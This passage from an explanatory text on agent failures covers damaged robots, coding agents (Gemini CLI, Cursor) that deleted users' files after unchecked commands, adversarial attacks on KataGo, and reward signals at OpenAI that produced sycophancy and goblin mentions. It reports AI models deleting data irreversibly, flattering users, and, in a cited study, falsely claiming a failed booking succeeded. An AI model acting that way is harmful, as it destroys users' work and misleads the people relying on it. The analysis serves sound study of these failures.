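where the bracket refers to the tested gait and *k* runs from 0 for an unrelated gait to 1 for the tested gait itself. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres a second and gets 0.10. A similar gait with *k* = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.12, while an unrelated gait keeps its prediction of 0.25 and becomes the better one to try. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The robot also gives some preference to gaits it is unsure about, and it stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

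Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait, using typical (median) speeds in metres a second:

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

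Across the four kinds of damage, recovery typically took 66 seconds and eight trials, and 95% of recoveries took no more than 134 seconds. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers found no gait that worked.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that this method assumes a robot can recover without a diagnosis. That is reasonable as long as the speed measurement is right. Like the heater with feedback, the robot can work around a bad actuator but not a bad sensor. If the camera underreported the speed, an undamaged robot would abandon a good gait and search unnecessarily for another.

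### The folder that did not exist

Software agents have actuators too. Gemini CLI is a Google assistant that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out programming with AI, asked it to move all the files out of a coding folder, according to a Mashable story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the sequence that Gupta reported:

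1. The agent issued a command to create the destination folder, and the command failed.
2. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and moved the files there.
3. The moves overwrote all but one of the files.
4. The agent tried to reverse the damage and could not.

Moving files to a folder that does not exist can destroy them, because the computer may treat the folder's name as a new file name. Suppose an agent moves three files, *notes*, *code* and *data*, one after another to a missing folder called *project*. The first move renames *notes* to *project*. The second gives *code* the same name and overwrites *notes*, and the third overwrites *code* with *data*. Only the contents of *data* survive, in a file named *project*.

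The evidence is Gupta's report and the agent's own explanation, which anuraag2601 posted for discussion in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had wrongly taken the later moves for successes. It also wrote that the files had gone to an unknown location, which is inconsistent with the moves having overwritten them. Such explanations are the agent's guesses after the event, but the folder was missing according to both accounts.

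Two errors together caused the loss. The folder command did nothing, so *a′* differed from *a*, which is an actuator fault. The agent then moved the files without checking that the folder existed, which is a policy fault. Fixing either fault would have saved the files, but commands to create folders fail for many ordinary reasons, such as a missing permission, and no one can prevent every failure. The missing check is therefore the more important fault. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) also emphasized weak error-checking.

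If the computer gave no error message, the agent's observation was also incomplete. The agent could have listed the contents of the parent folder if it had permission to. It told Gupta that security restrictions stopped it from searching outside the project folder. If the destination was outside that folder, the agent could act in a place it could not inspect, which is a bad combination of permissions for any agent.

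A user of Cursor, another coding assistant, reported a worse mismatch between the intended action and the result in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent had moved a folder and tried to delete the empty original. The computer misinterpreted the command, which contained quotation marks inside quotation marks, and deleted about 200 gigabytes from the main drive. Agents that operate a screen make a milder error of the same kind when they click beside the intended button.

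### Is it the motor or the sensor?

When an agent sees no result from an action, its sensor may be broken rather than its actuator. *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, written by a user of a Google coding agent, describes a search tool that returned no matches whenever the agent gave it a file's full path. The agent concluded that existing code was missing and began to damage it. The agent would have seen the same result if the tool had worked and the code had been missing.

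Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2022), in *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify the source of errors for agents*, studied this ambiguity with three simulated robots on a flat surface. A command base tells the second robot to move north and gets a report that its position has not changed. Either the robot's motor is broken, or the robot moved and its position sensor missed it. Repeating the order is useless, because both explanations predict the same report. A collision with another robot separates them:

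| Test | Report if the motor is broken | Report if the sensor is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Order the robot to move north | No movement | No movement |
| Have another robot push it north | Movement | No movement |

Utimula and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the collision, scoring each plan by the distance between the positions that the two explanations predict. Most plans score zero, so making small changes to a bad plan does not show how to reach a good one. They ran the learning 50 times from scratch with each of two types of neural network. With the simpler type, 94% of the resulting plans could be used to distinguish between the explanations, compared with 78% for the other. Once the base had identified the motor as the fault, it replanned so that the two healthy robots delivered their own loads and then pushed the third to its goal.

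A robot with both a broken sensor and a faulty motor would also report no movement after the push, so that result shows that the sensor is broken but does not rule out a faulty motor. The base covered only single faults. Everything took place in simulation, where a collision does no damage.

The same idea can show whether the heater that settled at 11 units has a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low or a valve that delivers ten elevenths of the command. Let the heater try some other command of *c* units, with the outdoor temperature still known to be 0. A low thermometer would read 2*c* − 2, and a weak valve would give a reading of 20*c*/11. The gap between these predictions is

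|2*c*/11 − 2| degrees.

Normal operation, at 11 units, is the only setting at which a faulty thermometer and a good one give the same reading, so it cannot reveal the fault. With the heat off, once the room has cooled to 0, the faulty thermometer reads −2 and the good one reads 0. This test leaves the room cold for a few hours.

Software agents can run such tests with almost no effort. An agent that gets no search results can search for a word it has just read in the same file. If that search also finds nothing, the search tool is broken. After creating a folder, the agent can write a small file there and read it back.

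### Feedback, checks and undo

Feedback works well for actuator errors that are steady and show up in a reliable reading, such as the weak valve's. When an actuator responds too late for feedback to work well, as in ANYmal's legs, the policy needs a model of the delay so that it can act in advance. For a discrete action such as creating a folder, the agent mostly needs to check that the intended result exists.

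How much a check helps depends on what the agent does after finding a failure. Suppose an action fails 100 times in 1,000, a check catches 90 of those failures, and the agent then tries once more. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first, 81 of the 90 retries succeed. The 9 that fail and the 10 failures the check missed leave a total of 19, down from 100. But if a robot is missing a leg, the same gait will fail again. Cully and colleagues' robot succeeded because it tried a different gait each time.

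A check can also wrongly report that an action failed, which can make the agent repeat it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches a robot's work, verifies success and suggests corrections. On tests of picking out the right moment in an action, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was right 91.3% of the time. That is accurate enough for a reported failure to prompt another check, but not for the robot to repeat the action on that report alone.

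Checking afterwards would not have helped the Cursor user, since the files were already gone. For destructive actions, the agent should keep the old state until it has checked the new one. Gupta's files would have survived if the agent had copied them, confirmed that the copies existed and only then deleted the originals. Snapshots, which let a user restore an earlier state of the disk, give similar protection. In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt used them to recover after Gemini CLI deleted the folder that held a project's history.

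Undo also works when the actuator is not at fault. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop led a coding agent to treat a live system as a duplicate and erase it. The deletion itself worked as intended. The agent's user, Grigorev, recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes without approval. Approval steps take time, so they make most sense for the few actions that nobody can reverse. A walking robot cannot undo a fall, so there is good reason to do most of its trial and error in simulation.

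### Robots in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the model as the company's most capable of this type. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. One model controlled the arms and hands while a second tracked the overall job, which makes it possible to detect a failed step.

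DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, their length or the pace of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 and 960 in 1,000 are both 96%, but a robot whose true rate is 90% could easily achieve the first. If the 96% applies to single brackets and the errors are independent, all ten brackets in a set would be right only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). A factory would then still need to check each container.

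Results on less repetitive work were much lower a few months earlier. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's figures for the previous version, announced in July:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
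| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

Version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task, in tests on more than 200 tasks.

None of these figures separates failures caused by the actuators from failures with other causes. The same hand unscrews a bulb 92% of the time and screws one in 36% of the time, so it is strong and agile enough to turn a bulb. Screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, and a failure there could come from the camera's view, the learned movement or small errors in the fingers. Recording both the finger positions the policy commanded and those the hand reached would show how often the hand caused the failure. More precise fingers would prevent only those failures, and would be useful only if the robot had the right objective.

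## A flawed learned policy: superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

Three of the four failure points are almost absent in Go. Both players see the whole board, so the observation matches the true state. Any legal move the program chooses is played exactly as chosen. The program's objective is to win, which is also what its designers want. If a very strong program loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat, the fault must lie in its policy.

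Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search looks ahead through possible continuations, using the network to decide which to follow and how good the resulting positions are. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search selected.

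### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
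3. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions with more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

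The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. A human player would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

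| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, since each comes from 50 games. But more search clearly helped KataGo, though it did not make it safe from the adversary.

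The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but such a weak player should win almost no games against them.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and reproduced the attack without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

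### Three defences, attacked again

KataGo's developers began repairing the flaw in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo at just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired network, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

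Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops a known attack may still fail against a new one.

Their second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. In each round 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play.

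The remaining defence changed the type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

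| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
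| Selected positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so a group the adversary would otherwise have lost survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, so the blunder is not due to missing input.

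The 467% reflects how little training the transformer program had more than how well it resisted attack. Its adversary started from the original one and needed about 410 further GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), fewer than the 563 used to train the transformer program. The result does show that convolutional networks are not the root cause of the problem.

The arms race also made KataGo a worse player. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had been through all nine rounds.

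Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard for robustness that resembles the substitution test. A program meets it if no observer could identify moments when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the defended programs fail because an amateur can avoid the ring and gift blunders almost every time.

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. In August 2026, AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announced that the Go analysis service had switched to KataGo's new transformer network, and that the new network analyzed games significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. Those gains are in ordinary play, and given how the earlier transformer fared, only an adversary trained against the new network could show whether it is also less vulnerable to ring attacks.

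### Average strength can hide a gap

Training makes a policy accurate in the situations it covers. In other situations, the policy still produces an answer, but that answer may be wrong because training never corrected it. The heater that learned its rule on mild days had this fault.

The same can happen with far more training data if some situations are rare enough. Suppose one self-play position in 100,000 contains a large ring and the network misjudges half of them. These errors add only 0.0005 percentage points to its average error rate, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct them. But if an opponent can steer most games towards a ring, these positions will come up often.

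Self-play may also keep such cases rare. If the network wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side has a reason to attack one, so the network gets little evidence that an attack would work. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs stop exploring in this way when they play only their equals. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the fact that programs with different networks share the flaw and self-play is one of the main things they still have in common.

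Results against other players can also be a misleading guide to how often a program errs. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a test of two programs for Awari, a simpler board game that researchers have solved completely. Both programs had seemed almost perfect, but they chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Are the attacks contrived?

This objection is strongest against the passing trick, which depends on how computers score a game. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's hopeless stones, and KataGo would win. Under the rules used in its training, those stones stay on the board and reduce its territory. KataGo still made a mistake under those rules, but the mistake wouldn't matter in most games between people.

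The ring attack wins by capturing stones, so it doesn't depend on the scoring. Another complaint is that the adversary needed over 2,000 GPU-days of practice against a frozen copy of its opponent to find the weakness. Pelrine needed only the game records to exploit it, and others have beaten programs whose networks were never public.

Large rings seldom come up in ordinary games. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaw before them. The flaw is unlikely to affect someone who uses KataGo to review a normal game.

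KataGo is also clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it but won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*). Shin had a two-stone head start, however, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won it by 11.5, in a quiet contest over territory. KataGo therefore gained seven points on Shin in that game, although an amateur stronger than most could have beaten it with a ring.

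KataGo plays far better than people in the positions that normally arise, but worse than an amateur in some positions that an opponent can create. An agent's average performance is a good guide to how well it will do in use only if it meets situations similar to those the average was calculated from.

A commenter in the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could fix, or a huge number of misjudgements. The defences suggest something in between. Most new attacks were variants of the ring, which people see as one idea and can learn to counter in minutes. KataGo's network, however, did not generalise from one variant to the next, and the gift attack shows that it has weaknesses other than rings.

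### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A policy's own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations, even without an adversary. This is a particular problem in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. The expert rarely makes a serious mistake, so the demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Suppose a task has *T* steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the policy errs on a fraction *ε* of the situations the expert meets. In the worst case, the first error takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, and it then gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at a given step averages at most *ε*, and it costs at most *T*. Adding this up over *T* steps gives

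extra cost ≤ *ε* × *T* × *T* = *εT*².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each one with the action the expert would have taken.
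4. Add these examples to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

With enough rounds, the bound falls to about *uTε*. Here *u* is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and *ε* is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. The following figures use an error rate of one in 1,000 and, for DAgger, mistakes that cost at most 5:

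| Steps (*T*) | Each mistake costs 1 (*εT*) | Every step after the first mistake is wrong | Ross and Bagnell's bound (*εT*²) | DAgger's approximate bound (5*εT*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 | 2 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the cost, whereas with DAgger the cost only doubles. The policy may err more often in the harder situations that DAgger includes, but even at twice the error rate, the last figure would be only 4. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, as when a car goes over a cliff, *u* is close to *T* and DAgger's advantage disappears.

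Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a track that floats in space in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the imitating policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was right next to one. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, and the policy learned to get free.

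DAgger brought a smaller gain in reading handwritten words, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Each guess can use the previous letter as a clue, so a wrong guess changes only one clue for the next letter, whereas a wrong turn changes the entire view from the kart.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that, when an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, a different measure of training error can remove the penalty for long tasks. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary smoothly, as a steering angle does. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grows by 10% a step, for instance, it exceeds 11 centimetres after 50 steps.

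Changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this growth in the worst cases. The first paper's two remedies instead change how the policy acts and the data it learns from. Action chunking commits the policy to several actions at a time. Exploratory data collection deliberately disturbs the expert so the demonstrations include recoveries.

### How far the remedies go

Targeted data works well against a known weakness. It stopped the kart's falls and KataGo's losses to the original adversary. The arms race resembles DAgger, since each round adds games from situations where the current policy fails. But the kart's track stays the same as the policy improves, while a Go adversary searches for whatever weakness is left. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so finding them with less computing would allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues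 also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single opponent of equal strength.

More search protects against some attacks better than others. Against the program from the arms race, one adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Other ring attacks still worked at 65,536. A likely reason is that the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, searching more positions changes little until the search reaches the capture itself.

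A policy that recognised unfamiliar positions could search longer or ask for help, but this remedy is the least developed of the three. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances doesn't work as a warning, because it stays above 99% while the ring is in danger. Comparing several Go programs has the same weakness as comparing sensors with a shared fault, because many of the programs misjudge rings. Wang and colleagues found a few signals deep inside KataGo's network that differ sharply between a position with a ring and an almost identical one with the ring broken. A detector might use these signals to spot rings, but it might miss a gift attack or a weakness that nobody has found yet.

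## A wrong objective: two reward signals at OpenAI

KataGo had the right objective but learned a flawed policy. Training can also succeed on the wrong objective, so that the policy earns high scores for behavior the designers don't want. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has described two such cases. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025 newer models kept mentioning goblins in unrelated answers.

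### Several scores added together

The fullest account of the flattery is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To make a model for ChatGPT, the company starts with a network already trained on large amounts of data. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, in which several reward signals score the model's own responses.

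The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. The stated objective *R* combines these signals, so it depends on what each one measures and on their relative weights.

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

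An invented example shows how a change of weight can reverse what a model learns. A user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 1 − 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The honest reply wins if *w* is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins if *w* is above 0.5.

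Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training then does with such a gap. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each response by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* measures how hard the training optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With only two replies,

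odds of flattery after training = odds before × *e*^(*β* × (flattering reward − honest reward)).

If the untrained model flatters 20% of the time, the results are:

| Strength of optimisation (*β*) | Flattery with thumbs weight 0.4 | Flattery with thumbs weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 20 | 5% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 93% |

The same procedure nearly eliminates flattery with one set of weights and makes it almost universal with the other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had earlier found a similar reversal in a real language model. More optimisation for an ordinary reward made the model more sycophantic, but optimisation made it less sycophantic when the reward included a penalty for sycophancy.

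The example also shows how changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. With a thumbs weight of 0.4, the honest reply leads by 0.08. If three changes each cut this lead by 0.03, each passes when engineers test it alone, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01.

Average scores can mislead too. Suppose that every honest reply scores 0.7, while 95% of flattering replies score 0.6 and the other 5% score 1. Honest replies score higher on average, but stronger optimisation favours the few flattering replies that score 1. Flattery falls from 20% to 17% at *β* = 5, then rises to 25% at *β* = 10 and 84% at *β* = 20. A check early in training would have found less flattery and missed the later rise.

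### Tests with the same blind spot

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, and hands-on trials by expert staff. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The A/B tests looked good and the offline tests generally did too, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

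The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on the same kind of information as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well both in training and in the test. In the same way, the owner of the heater whose thermometer reads 2 degrees low cannot discover the error by checking the room with that thermometer. A useful check has to use a different measure of what the designers want, for example by asking the model about claims known to be false and counting how often it agrees.

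The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details that OpenAI left out. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI called the update HH internally. In A/B tests, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too inclined to prolong conversations and praise the user.

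The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A new test would help if OpenAI is right that its tests missed the fault. But if the employees are right, people had found the fault and the company gave more weight to its metrics, so it would also have to let such warnings stop a launch.

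Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs-up ratings was risky. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of going.

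In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of users, while it treated the rest appropriately. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. User ratings were the only reward in these experiments, whereas ChatGPT had other signals that counteracted them, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect was in GPT-4o.

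OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and this version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI introduced the new thumbs signal only with the April update, so something else in training must have contributed to the earlier sycophancy.

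The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases span a much longer period than the few days of the April update, and they do not establish how often flattery was the cause, but they show why a fault in tone can be serious.

### A reward for goblins

The goblins did little harm, and OpenAI traced their origin in more detail in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users of the newer models reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", one of several collected in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

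In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the search. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

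A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which could be an increase from 4 to 11 per 100,000 responses or from 4 to 11 per 100. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici criticises OpenAI for leaving out the absolute rates and for not estimating how much each suspected cause contributed.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. This was partly because its instructions asked for playful language that undercuts pretension.

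To see whether training had also played a part, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word, so that tasks about fantasy stories, for instance, would not distort the result. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words.

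Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word, leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again. Still, the result fits the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, and together these findings are good evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions.

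In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), the computer scientist Christoph Riedl similarly explains that OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, but a model can find a much narrower way to score well on it. OpenAI wanted an enthusiastic and playful mentor, but the reward gave extra points for mentioning creatures.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins turned up elsewhere too. The company's explanation is a feedback loop:

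1. The Nerdy reward favours playful responses, and some of these mention creatures.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such mentions more common in Nerdy responses.
3. The habit carries over to responses without the Nerdy instructions, since training for one personality changes a network that also produces the others.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
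5. The model learns to imitate these examples, goblins included, so its later responses contain more of them.

OpenAI's evidence for the third step is that mentions of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The rise was less even among released models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions increased by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 453% in Cynical, according to Northeastern Global News. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* adds that mentions fell in Efficient and Professional. The instructions for those two may have discouraged playful language enough to hide the habit.

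The objective was at fault in the first two steps, since training produced the behavior that was rewarded. In the third step, the policy applied a lesson too widely, as the heater did when it used its mild-weather rule on a cold day, because no one had rewarded goblins outside the Nerdy personality. The objective was at fault again in the fourth step. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, so a model trained on examples full of goblins has learned correctly if it mentions them.

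This loop explains why removing the personality did not solve the problem. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins. A closer search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

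A forum essay, *The goblins are the paperclips*, points out that OpenAI caught the habit because it was a single noun that anyone could search for. A slight tendency to use certain tools more often, or to frame choices in a particular way, could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice. The essay also suggests that such spreading happens much more often than the known cases indicate. That is plausible, but one easily found case cannot show how many others there are.

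### Wrong and incomplete objectives

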